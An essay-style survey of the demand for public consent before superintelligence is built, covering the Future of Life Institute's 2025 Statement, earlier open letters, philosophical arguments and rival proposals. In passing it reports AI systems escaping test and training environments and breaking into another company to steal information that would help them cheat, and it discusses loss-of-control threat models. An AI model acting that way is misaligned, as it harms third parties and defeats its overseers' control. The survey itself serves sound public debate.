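# Public Consent as a Condition for Building Superintelligence

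## What the demand says and where it came from

Public consent as a condition for building superintelligence is the idea that nobody should develop AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks until the public has agreed to it. Many leading AI companies openly aim to build such a system. Much of the argument over that aim is about safety, meaning whether anyone could control the system and what would happen if nobody could. Public consent is about who has the right to decide whether anyone should try to build it.

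The best-known form of the demand is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter dated 22 October 2025. In 30 words, its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay in force until scientists broadly agreed that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the project had "strong public buy-in". A short preamble defines superintelligence and lists worries about it, from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction. The letter includes no draft law or timetable and doesn't mention any country or agency.

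The institute has used more than one definition of superintelligence. Its launch press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than the definition in the Statement people signed. A system that beat every mathematician, programmer and lawyer but was poor at enough other tasks could meet the press release's definition without meeting the Statement's.

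### The organiser and the signatories

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that campaigns on extreme risks from powerful technologies. Its president is Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its executive director is Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder. The Statement came out in October 2025. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reported the release for the Associated Press on the day it happened, and the institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, gives the same date. Two of the institute's web pages give other dates. The press release is dated 27 March 2026, although it describes the launch as happening "today", and a list of open letters gives 22 September 2025.

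The signatories agree on little else. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed, as did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who once chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Other signatories include a former president of Ireland, two evangelical leaders, a co-founder of Apple, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Kate Bush. According to the newsletter, some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry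 and 800 others want a ban* noted the absence of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk.

The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day and almost 65,000 by the end of October. A later count on the Statement's page is 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's list of open letters, in a version from March 2026 or later, shows 134,015. Even the higher number is a tiny fraction of any public whose buy-in might count, and the signers selected themselves.

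### From a pause to a condition

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the Statement as less demanding than one open letter from 2023 and more demanding than another. The first of these letters barely mentions the public.

That letter was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months. The institute asked whether we should automate away all jobs, even the fulfilling ones, build minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. It added, "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

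The later demand grew from this, but the remedy in the 2023 letter gave the public no role. Laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, outside experts were to audit them, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause voluntarily. The word "unelected" suggests, if anything, that elected officials should decide, rather than the public directly. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures. No major company paused, and Musk, the letter's most prominent signatory, was then quietly founding his own AI company, as O'Brien recalls.

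The second letter came on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The letter didn't require anyone to stop work or satisfy anyone else before continuing. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic could therefore sign it without changing their plans, whereas a ban on what their companies were trying to build would have conflicted with those plans.

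The 2025 Statement differs from both in how its prohibition would end. A six-month pause expires automatically, but the prohibition has no end date and lifts only when two conditions are met, so the burden falls on whoever wants to build. Aguirre had been moving in this direction in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), where he wrote that "humanity must decide" how far to go as AI systems begin to exceed human abilities. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), endorsed by unions, faith groups and campaign organisations, has since repeated both conditions almost unchanged, and legislators have drafted bills that echo them. According to Hardin (2026), the coalition behind the declaration wrote it over several in-person workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The coalition did not define public buy-in when it did so.

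### Two conditions, two questions

The first condition concerns whether superintelligence can be built safely, and the second whether people want it built. Tegmark kept them apart in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who thinks the proposed ban too nebulous to turn into law. As transcribed by Shapira, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark argued that to reject the Statement is to allow construction with no consensus that the result can be controlled "or that people even want it". Either condition can hold without the other:

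| | The public wants it built | The public does not want it built |
|---|---|---|
| **Scientists agree it will be safe** | Both conditions hold and the ban can lift. | The ban stays. Example: a fully controllable system that would leave every human worker without a job, which most people reject. |
| **Scientists do not agree it will be safe** | The ban stays. Example: a public eager for new cures, while researchers still cannot say how to control the system that would find them. | The ban stays on both counts. |

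The top right cell is the reason for the second condition, and the signatories' motives suggest that some of them belong there. Tegmark, who had spoken to many of them, said in the same debate that Mullen worried about loss of control as a threat to national security. Bannon objected to a world in which American workers live on handouts because machines do everything better. Faith leaders thought the project an affront to human dignity, and some resented the idea of engineers in San Francisco building a new god. Good enough evidence of control might satisfy Mullen, but it would not address the objections of Bannon or the faith leaders, because a superintelligence under human control could still make people redundant.

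Not every supporter distinguishes the two conditions so clearly. Russell described the Statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which fairly describes the first condition but omits the second. Bengio included both in the press release, asking for systems that scientists have shown to be incapable of harming people and for the public to have "a much stronger say" in the decisions.

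Both conditions are about what people believe, so scientists could reach a consensus on safety and still be wrong. They would also have to agree that superintelligence *will be* developed safely, which means judging the conduct of the companies and governments developing it as well as the state of the science.

### What the Statement leaves undefined

The words "strong public buy-in" have no gloss anywhere in the Statement. At least five things are missing.

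- Whose support counts. "The public" might be Americans, the citizens of each country able to build superintelligence, or everyone alive.
- How anyone would measure it. A poll, a referendum and a parliamentary vote held in the same month could give three different answers.
- How much is enough. "Strong" presumably means more than 51%, but it could mean 60% or 90%.
- How long the support must last. A week of enthusiasm after a medical breakthrough might satisfy the wording, and there is no provision for restoring the ban if opinion later turns.
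- Who declares the condition met. As things stand a president, a company or the institute itself could announce that the public had bought in.

Tegmark has said that the vagueness was deliberate, "not a bug, but a feature". In the debate with Ball, he argued by analogy that people could agree that they wanted to ban child pornography before anyone had settled whether a child meant someone under 16 or under 18. The agreement created political will, and specialists then worked out the details. He used child labour to make the same argument in an earlier exchange that Mowshowitz records. The preamble fits this account, because the institute's stated purpose was to make it common knowledge that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

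The analogy fits some of the undefined terms better than others. Lawmakers can define "superintelligence" or "development" as they once defined "child". But "public buy-in" refers to the party whose approval lifts the ban, so leaving it undefined leaves open who has that power.

Tegmark's procedure for the first condition is something like a US Food and Drug Administration for AI, which would require a company to persuade independent experts that its system meets safety standards before release. He cites nuclear reactors, whose builders, he says, must calculate a meltdown risk below one in 10,000 years before construction starts. His other examples are medicines, aircraft, cars and restaurant kitchens. In all these cases an expert or inspector gives the approval without a public vote, so they are precedents only for the first condition.

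There are only hints about the second. The press release says a new poll shows that superintelligence "sorely" lacks public buy-in, which implies that a poll could also show the reverse. Yet that poll offered proof of safety as the condition and did not mention public agreement. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30% of American adults wanted superhuman AI never to be developed, and 34% wanted it developed only once someone had confirmed it was safe. Tegmark told O'Brien that he hoped to stigmatise the race "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in", which suggests that he expects a government to impose the ban, and perhaps to lift it.

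### Consent, consultation and acquiescence

The office term "buy-in" blurs the differences between consent, consultation and acquiescence, which matter here. Suppose one of four flatmates wants a dog. If she asks the other three and will drop the idea if they refuse, their yes is consent. If she asks, listens to one flatmate describe an allergy, and gets the dog anyway, she has consulted them. If she comes home with the dog without asking and nobody objects, they have acquiesced. A month later the three cases may look the same from outside, but a refusal would have stopped her only in the first.

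Aguirre complains that the AI companies have not even consulted the public. "No one's really asked almost anybody else, 'Is this what we want?'", he told NBC News, in remarks that Engadget reprinted. In the press release, he said that the institute had now asked humanity and that humanity found the companies' course unacceptable. The institute had polled adults in one country. This was consultation on a modest scale, and the respondents had no power to halt anything by saying no.

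Companies may settle for less than consent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the Statement, remembers hearing there that "we need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level across the board), because otherwise people would be angry and would not let the company build it. This is one man's memory, quoted by Mowshowitz, but it shows how easily buy-in can come to mean that the public does not get in the way.

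The prohibition settles part of what the phrase leaves open. Without a ban, the builders can proceed as long as the public acquiesces. Under a ban that can be lifted only with public support, people would have to come out in favour first, and they could refuse by withholding their support. That brings buy-in close to consent, provided that support is counted honestly. As with any group decision, though, the group can agree to something that some of its members oppose. If three of the flatmates want the dog, the flat may have agreed to it without the consent of the one who is allergic.

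### What is new in the demand

A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the cellphone, had ever met the Statement's two criteria. Some might have, but none was required to. Voters have sometimes decided on a single power plant, a national nuclear programme, or one country's rules for a new technique, but the technology continued elsewhere whatever they chose. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics as things society has paused. Scientists and governments brought about those pauses, and no worldwide rule required public approval to end them.

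The closest precedent comes from genetics. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on human gene editing declared it irresponsible to make heritable changes to embryos in the clinic until the safety problems were solved and there was broad societal consensus that the particular use was appropriate. The Statement, published almost ten years later, also pairs a scientific condition with a public one. But the geneticists were advising their own profession and wanted laboratory research to continue. The signatories of 2025 want a legal prohibition that covers development as well as use, and since their text names no country, as written it applies to everyone.

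## The case for requiring public consent

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders said that AI companies were losing control of their technology, "with potentially cataclysmic results". In his Senate office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he also objected to leaving the future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" and said that people throughout the world must determine it.

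Supporters of a consent condition make four main arguments, about imposed risk, self-government, legitimacy and stability. They often mix these arguments, as Sanders did, but the arguments rest on different premises and require different amounts of public agreement.

### Imposed risk

Suppose a man wants to store explosives in his cellar, and has worked out that the chance of an accident is small. Most people would still think he needs the agreement of the family next door, whose house would go up with his. The argument from imposed risk applies the same thought to superintelligence:

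1. Nobody may expose other people to a grave risk without their agreement.
2. Anyone who develops superintelligence exposes everyone to a grave risk.
3. So nobody may develop superintelligence without everyone's agreement.

Campaigners focus mostly on the second premise. Russell points out, in a comment that Hardin reprints, that the developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. Casar said that superintelligence could put Americans' security, freedom and lives at risk, and complained that advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who has proposed a ban in the British Parliament, argues in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that a superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as much as the rest of the world. He also describes how some OpenAI systems escaped their test environment,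 reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, which had not agreed to be part of the test. The systems broke in to steal information that would help them cheat.

The first premise has a longer history, much of it in arguments about nuclear power. In *Nuclear Power and Public Policy* (1980), the American philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette objected that people who lived near reactors bore the risk of an accident, yet Congress had capped the industry's liability at $560 million, a small fraction of the possible damage estimated in a government study. In that book and in *Risk and Rationality* (1991), she argued that whether a risk is acceptable depends not only on its size but also on whether the people who bear it agreed to it, share in the benefits and can get compensation. Where experts cannot say how likely a catastrophe is, she would put the burden of proof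 on those who want to impose the risk. Superintelligence does badly by these standards, because experts disagree widely about the odds of catastrophe and an accident that killed everyone would leave nobody to compensate.

But people impose risks on one another all the time. Drivers expose pedestrians to a small chance of death without their consent, and airlines do the same to people who live under flight paths. If the first premise requires each person's agreement, a single objector could stop all traffic, and almost nobody thinks one person should have that power.

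The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson probably has the best answer to this, in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). He thinks people have a right not to have risks imposed on them, but that the right gives way when the risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Traffic roughly qualifies, because pedestrians also take buses and receive parcels, drivers need licences and insurance, and voters can press for lower speed limits. Superintelligence doesn't qualify at present. A farmer in Malawi imposes no comparable risk on engineers in San Francisco, has no insurer to claim from, and cannot vote for anyone who regulates them. Crashes also kill a few people at a time, so the survivors can change the rules, whereas superintelligence might leave no survivors.

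Hansson's answer keeps the first premise but weakens it. People at risk can still demand fair rules that they have the power to change, but they no longer have individual vetoes.

The argument from grave danger may also justify a ban that no public vote could lift, which goes further than a consent condition. If a project is likely to kill everyone, a 70% vote in favour would not make it acceptable to impose it on the other 30%. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues for a treaty because no technical solution in sight would keep humans in control. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, doesn't propose a public vote that could lift the ban, and neither does Sobel. Sanders and Casar want their ban to be permanent. A signatory of the Statement who writes for RUSI, a British defence think tank, accuses the industry of "gambling with humanity's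 future" but keeps both of the Statement's conditions for lifting the ban.

### Self-government

A superintelligence that harmed nobody could still end self-government. It might manage the economy, the courts and the army so well that governments stopped overruling it, and after 20 years officials might no longer understand enough to try.

Supporters of requiring public consent argue that people have a right to rule themselves through institutions they can correct, and that superintelligence could take this ability away by shifting decisions to machines or to the few people who control them. They conclude that those who would lose this power must first agree to give it up. Under the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, this consent must come from people in every country.

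Miotti supports the second premise on national security grounds. He writes that defence institutions assume humans control the most dangerous weapons, whereas superintelligent systems would pursue their own objectives. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, also accept a version of the premise. In a post that Faisal (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they warn that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose aims are exactly those its makers intended, if it were far enough beyond human understanding.

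John Locke's 17th-century *Second Treatise of Government* bears on who could give this consent. Locke argued that legislators hold only power lent by the people, so they may make laws but may not make new legislators. On this view, a parliament could regulate or fund superintelligence but could not give it the power to govern.

However, governments do hand decisions to other bodies, usually without asking voters first. They let central banks set interest rates. Britain joined the European Communities in 1973 after a vote in Parliament and didn't hold a referendum until 1975. Few people think such transfers are invalid, probably because they can be undone. Parliament can change a central bank's mandate, and Britain has since left the European Union. So the argument is strongest when a transfer of power would be irreversible. If people could always take the power back, letting a superintelligence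 make some decisions would be more like setting up a central bank.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that humans must always keep control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Human control would answer the objection to rule by machines, but it would not prevent rule by a few people, since five executives with an obedient superintelligence would also be humans in control. OpenAI recognises this problem in *Introducing AI Futures*, where it rejects the idea that one company or oligopoly should control the economy or "the basic architecture of human society".

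### Legitimacy, and two kinds of consent

In "Justification and Legitimacy" (1999), the philosopher A. John Simmons distinguishes whether an institution does good from whether it has a right to rule a particular group of people. Similarly, if a neighbour lets herself in and reorganises the kitchen, the owner may find it much improved and still want the key back.

Applied to superintelligence, the argument treats the decision to build it as political, because superintelligence would reorder everyone's lives whoever built it. Political decisions have authority only if the people subject to them have authorised someone to decide. Nobody has authorised the AI companies to make this decision, so they would have no right to impose superintelligence even if it cured most cancers.

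This argument often comes with a charge of hypocrisy. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, of praising democracy while their companies press on without the people's consent. OpenAI's own record gives the charge some support. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever wrote that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems", though they admitted that they did not know how to design a mechanism for this. But the same post treated the decision to build superintelligence as already made, saying that trying to stop it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and that "we have to get it right".

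A company might reply that people would agree if they understood what they were being offered. This reply appeals to hypothetical consent, which is what reasonable people would accept, rather than actual consent, which people have given. Amodei's reasons for continuing would fit such an appeal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that AI will bring great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that it can be built safely. A reasonable person might well accept all three claims, but that doesn't show that anyone has consented.

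Hypothetical consent is sometimes a good reason to act. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would surely agree. If the patient is awake, however, the surgeon has to ask, and must not operate if the patient refuses, however foolish the refusal. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the point about agreements in general in 1973, when he wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". The public, like the patient who is awake, can be asked, so its hypothetical consent is a poor substitute for its actual answer.

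Hypothetical consent can also be used to argue against the builders. In 1793 Immanuel Kant used it to test laws, arguing that a law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it. A majority excited by the prospect of new medicines might vote for a gamble that no reasonable person would accept on behalf of the minority. Hypothetical consent is therefore more useful as an additional check on a proposal's terms than as a substitute for actual consent.

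David Hume raised the most serious problem with requiring actual consent in 1748, which is that almost nobody has ever agreed to live under their government. To say that people consent by staying put, he wrote, is like saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule because he doesn't jump into the sea. If authority needs each person's actual consent, a state that banned superintelligence would have no authority either. Defenders of the argument therefore have to concede that some form of collective consent is enough, such as a fair election whose losers get another chance. The companies would still lack authority by that standard, since nobody elected them.

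Hume's example of the sleeper is also a reason to doubt that people have consented to AI by using it. Many use a chatbot because their employer expects it or their competitors use one, and they know little about how its maker plans to develop it. Even a willing and well-informed customer has agreed only to use the chatbot.

### Stability

The stability argument is the most practical of the four. Its premises are that moving to a world with superintelligence would take years of cooperation from voters, workers and governments, and that people undo what others force on them. Anyone who wants the transition to last should therefore get public support first.

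Sanders, Casar, Sobel and Miotti hardly use this argument, which is understandable because they want to prevent the transition. The argument should appeal more to the companies. According to Kokotajlo, his colleagues at OpenAI already had it in mind when they talked about selling the public on AGI.

There is already some evidence of a backlash. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports an assessment that voters used the American midterm elections of November 2026 to signal that they were "unhappy about AI". The Democrats who take over Congress in January appear to have noticed. Public opposition has reversed policy on a new technology before. European regulators approved several genetically modified crops in the 1990s, but after a public outcry, governments blocked new approvals from 1998 until 2004. Over the same years, however, American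 farmers came to plant modified seed on most of their soybean fields because the public acquiesced, though no one had asked for its consent.

Public support can also come after a policy begins. Most people in Stockholm opposed a charge for driving into the city before a trial began in January 2006, and a narrow majority voted to keep it that September. A government that required support beforehand would not have learned that opinion would change. But the city could have ended the trial by switching off the cameras. Superintelligence may not allow a trial of that kind, which also creates a difficulty for the stability argument. That argument is strongest before anyone builds superintelligence, because a backlash deters builders only while it can still stop them. If a company or government built superintelligence before the public turned against it, the system might help its owners resist efforts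 to reverse the decision.

### Leaving it to the developers

The alternative to public consent is for developers to decide among themselves. Altman and Brockman proposed a version of this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. They say AI should "maximize human empowerment", and they treat this aim as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it surpasses people.

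Altman and Brockman want the leading laboratories to agree on shared limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to humans. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They suggest measuring capability with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they want every leading laboratory to make the same commitment.

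This idea has some merit, because the laboratories could start without waiting for a law, and a shared rule would protect a cautious company from losing ground to a reckless one. Sanders's office complained in September that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to stop if their systems became unsafe but had taken no meaningful steps to keep those promises. There has been some action since. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an agent escaped a training environment, and Faisal reports that Anthropic is delaying its next generation of models by at least six weeks.

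In each case, though, the company decided when to stop and will decide when to resume. The wider proposal has the same weakness. Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Faisal adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity scores, because they come from its internal code. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they give it no means of deciding and do not mention governments. In 2023 they had at least proposed an international authority with powers of inspection.

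Amodei published a different plan on the same day. He wants legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and speed limits, with democratic governments helping to set the pace. This would make the companies accountable, but he also calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. His plan would give elected governments a say in the speed of development but leave much of the decision about whether to continue to the companies.

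### Which arguments need a vote

An agreement among laboratories satisfies none of the four arguments, except possibly the one about stability, since a successful agreement might calm the public enough. Accountable government, in which elected officials decide and voters can later remove them, satisfies more of the arguments than campaigners for a referendum might expect.

Accountable government satisfies the argument from imposed risk once Hansson has weakened the first premise, at least for people who can vote for the government concerned. It also satisfies the argument from legitimacy, provided that the government really decides. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, by a Labour signatory of the Statement, makes this kind of case. The party's manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI, and the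 article asks the government to keep that promise because it had introduced no bill more than a year later. Accountable government may also give campaigners an answer they dislike. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back Sobel's ban, which the government said was not the right approach. British voters can hold that against the government at the next election.

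Stability needs less again. A government that keeps an eye on public opinion will usually do, and sometimes acquiescence will.

The remaining argument is from self-government. The Daily Maverick column *When did the rest of us consent to AI?* calls for a referendum on transformative technologies that affect all of humanity. Of the four arguments, only this one supports anything so direct, and only where a superintelligence would take over powers that people could not later recover. In that case, voters might no longer be able to correct a bad decision by electing different officials. Locke's legislators would be giving away powers that were only lent to them, so they would have to ask the voters first.

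## The case against requiring public consent

Most critics attack a ban on superintelligence and say little about public buy-in. The consent condition makes a separate difference only when scientists have agreed that superintelligence will be safe and people still don't want it. Its defenders therefore can't rely on the danger of extinction and must justify the public's right to refuse something that experts have judged safe.

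### Populism

A reader of Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, compared the proposed ban to "defund the police" and "build the wall", slogans that mean only that somebody should do something. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* complains that the Statement puts fear ahead of foresight. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* accuses campaign groups of surveying people to find messages that will turn them against AI. These complaints amount to a charge of populism. On this view, a consent condition would turn a hard policy question into a contest to frighten the most voters, and the winners would call the result the will of the people.

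Political scientists use the word "populism" more narrowly. Many have adopted Cas Mudde's 2004 definition, under which populists divide society into a pure people and a corrupt elite, treat each group as being of one mind, and think politics should express the people's general will. Jan-Werner Müller adds in *What Is Populism?* (2016) that populists claim that they alone speak for the people, and that anyone who disagrees is therefore not properly part of the people.

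Some of the campaigning fits this account. Sanders describes a corrupt elite when he refers to a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs". In the debate that Shapira hosted, Tegmark said Bannon, Rice and the faith leaders had in common that "they're all human". He contrasted them with a "small fringe group from Silicon Valley" that wanted to build aliens, although engineers who want superintelligence are human too.

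The condition itself fits populism less well. Even if the public wanted superintelligence, the Statement would not allow it to be built until scientists agreed that it would be safe, and few populists would give experts that power. Measuring public support also assumes that people disagree, whereas populists in Müller's account think they already know what the people want.

But the scientists' veto can only hold back a public that is too keen. A public that is too frightened could still block a safe superintelligence, which would then meet the same fate as genetically modified crops in Europe. Ball told Tegmark that America's founders distrusted "raw democratic impulse" and balanced it with deliberative bodies. That is a good reason to be careful about how the public decides, but the public could still give its consent through a deliberative body, such as a legislature or a citizens' assembly.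 In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) agrees with the critics that slogans won't slow AI down, and proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both laboratories and governments.

### Vetocracy

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama uses the word "vetocracy" for a system in which so many parties can block action that little gets done. In *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), he argued that the United States had become one because committees, courts, both chambers of Congress and well-funded lobbies could each stop measures that most voters wanted. The idea draws on George Tsebelis's work on veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement is needed for any change.

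Requiring more approvals makes a proposal less likely to pass. If a proposal needs the approval of four bodies, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, it has a 41% chance of passing. With ten such bodies, the chance is 11%. In both cases the most likely outcome is inaction, even though each body probably favours the change, because inaction needs nobody's approval.

Requiring public consent adds another veto player, the public, which often has no opinion. Suppose 45% of people wanted a safe superintelligence, 25% opposed it and 30% were unsure. Supporters would easily outnumber opponents, but few people would call that strong buy-in. Opponents could then block the project by keeping the undecided unsure, without having to convince them that superintelligence was a bad idea.

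Ball gave Tegmark a more specific version of this worry, imagining a future model, GPT-7, that does a great deal of good but also displaces jobs. He thought that none of the nine Supreme Court justices would say it was going to take over the world if they had to vote on it, but that a panel of union representatives and other stakeholders might block it if asked whether it would be good for the economy. Koopman and Frazier (2026) similarly complain in *Myopathy of Bernie & AOC's pausing data centers* that a bill to halt data centre construction "rations progress through politics".

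Tegmark agreed that the danger was real. He proposed starting with one light requirement, that companies make a quantitative case that their system won't overthrow the US government. This works for a regulator, because the law can limit its grounds for refusal. It doesn't help with public consent, since voters can refuse for any reason, including concern about their jobs.

A better reply is that vetoes already favour the builders. Tegmark pointed out in the debate that an American company could legally release a superintelligence without meeting any safety standard. Anyone who wants to stop it has to get a bill through the House, the Senate and usually the president. Ball spoke approvingly of how hard it is to pass new laws in America. He and the Statement's supporters both rely on a default that applies when the government doesn't act, but they disagree about whether that default should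 let companies build or make them wait. Fukuyama's complaint was also about minorities who frustrate majorities, and a national majority vote would let the majority decide.

The reply fails if every country must agree separately. Even if each of 190 countries had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is about 15%.

### Status quo bias and the reversal test

People tend to like what they have because they have it. In "The Reversal Test" (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and some with frequent power cuts. When researchers offered them different combinations of reliability and price, about 60% of those with a reliable supply and 58% of those with frequent cuts preferred the service they already had. Only about 6% of each group preferred the other group's service.

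Bostrom and Ord's test is a way of catching this bias in arguments about policy. It goes as follows:

1. Take some quantity that a person doesn't want to increase, because they think the results would be bad overall.
2. Ask whether they think a decrease would be bad too.
3. If so, they believe that the present level is about the best available, which would be a coincidence, so they owe an explanation.
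4. If they have none, suspect status quo bias.

Their main example was human intelligence. Many people oppose raising it by genetic means, but hardly anyone wants to lower it.

Someone who would refuse superintelligence even after scientists had agreed that it was safe might also dislike the idea of returning to the AI of 2015. That person would need to explain why the best level of AI capability happens to be the one laboratories have already reached. Some people don't face this problem because they would gladly go back. Others can explain why the next step differs from earlier ones. Bannon's worry about handouts, for example, arises only when machines do nearly everything better than people. Someone who shares that worry can want AI to improve up to that point and no further without being biased towards the status quo.

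Bostrom and Ord offer a second test for people who can answer the first. Suppose a chemical in the water supply were about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a genetic therapy could cancel out the effect. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the chemical disappears, so anyone who keeps the therapy will become cleverer than people were at the start. If nobody would then want to undo it, the original objection to raising intelligence looks weak. A similar case for AI would be a disease that slowed medical researchers down and a better model that restored their old pace. Few people would switch the model off once the researchers recovered. But this is an argument for somewhat better AI, which the Statement permits. It doesn't extend to a system that outperformed every human at almost everything, because such a system would not be restoring a lost ability.

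The test also applies to the consent condition itself. If a safe superintelligence had already been running for ten years, would supporters of the condition switch it off unless the public strongly backed keeping it on? If they would, they believe that such a system needs consent whether or not it already exists, and they aren't favouring the status quo. If they would leave it running until the public strongly backed switching it off, they need a reason for treating the two cases differently. The obvious reason is that people can reconsider a decision to wait every year but may never be able to reverse a decision to build.

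Individual voters may still refuse simply because they are attached to the present. The test gives others grounds to argue with them, but it doesn't invalidate their refusal.

### Would earlier technologies have passed?

Some new technologies have caused moral panics and others have not. One reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that any technology had met the Statement's two conditions, and suggested that every new one had caused a moral panic.

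The polio vaccine came close to meeting both conditions. In 1954 about 1.8 million American children took part in a trial of Jonas Salk's vaccine, and many of their parents signed forms *requesting* a place. When researchers announced the following April that it worked, people rang church bells. (Within weeks, faulty batches from one manufacturer had paralysed about 200 people and killed ten, so meeting both conditions is no guarantee of safety.)

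In vitro fertilisation would at first have failed a public consent requirement. A Harris poll in 1969 found that most Americans thought it went against God's will. In August 1978, a few weeks after the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, Gallup found about 60% in favour.

The Swiss canton of Graubünden imposed something very like a consent condition on cars. Its government banned them from the roads in 1900, and its men, who alone could vote, voted on the question ten times before they allowed cars in 1925.

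The claim that nothing would have passed is therefore wrong, but in vitro fertilisation and Stockholm's congestion charge do support a narrower complaint, that public approval often comes only after experience. Ball prefers that order. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", with people having an impulse and the government responding to it. The voters of Graubünden could watch people drive cars in Zurich for 25 years before making up their minds, but nobody will be able to watch a superintelligence operate in a neighbouring region first. They can watch weaker AI, which should help them judge somewhat, but they can't learn from it what life would be like after people had lost the ability to run things themselves.

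### A permanent ban, and the cost of waiting

The same reader called the conditions an excuse to stamp on AI "more or less forever". CBS News reported that Russell, when he signed, had said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In an exchange that Mowshowitz records, Ball wrote that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had simply proposed a permanent ban, and that his worry was the "until proven safe" part. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had thought that part was a concession to people like Ball.

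In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) has the more common reaction. He opposes the bill because its ban would be permanent and unilateral, but he thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. For critics like him, a ban with conditions for lifting it is an improvement over a permanent one.

Public consent can lift the prohibition only if someone asks the public. Most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's own poll had not permanently ruled out superhuman AI, but the Statement doesn't require anyone to ask them even once. A fixed schedule of votes would answer much of this objection.

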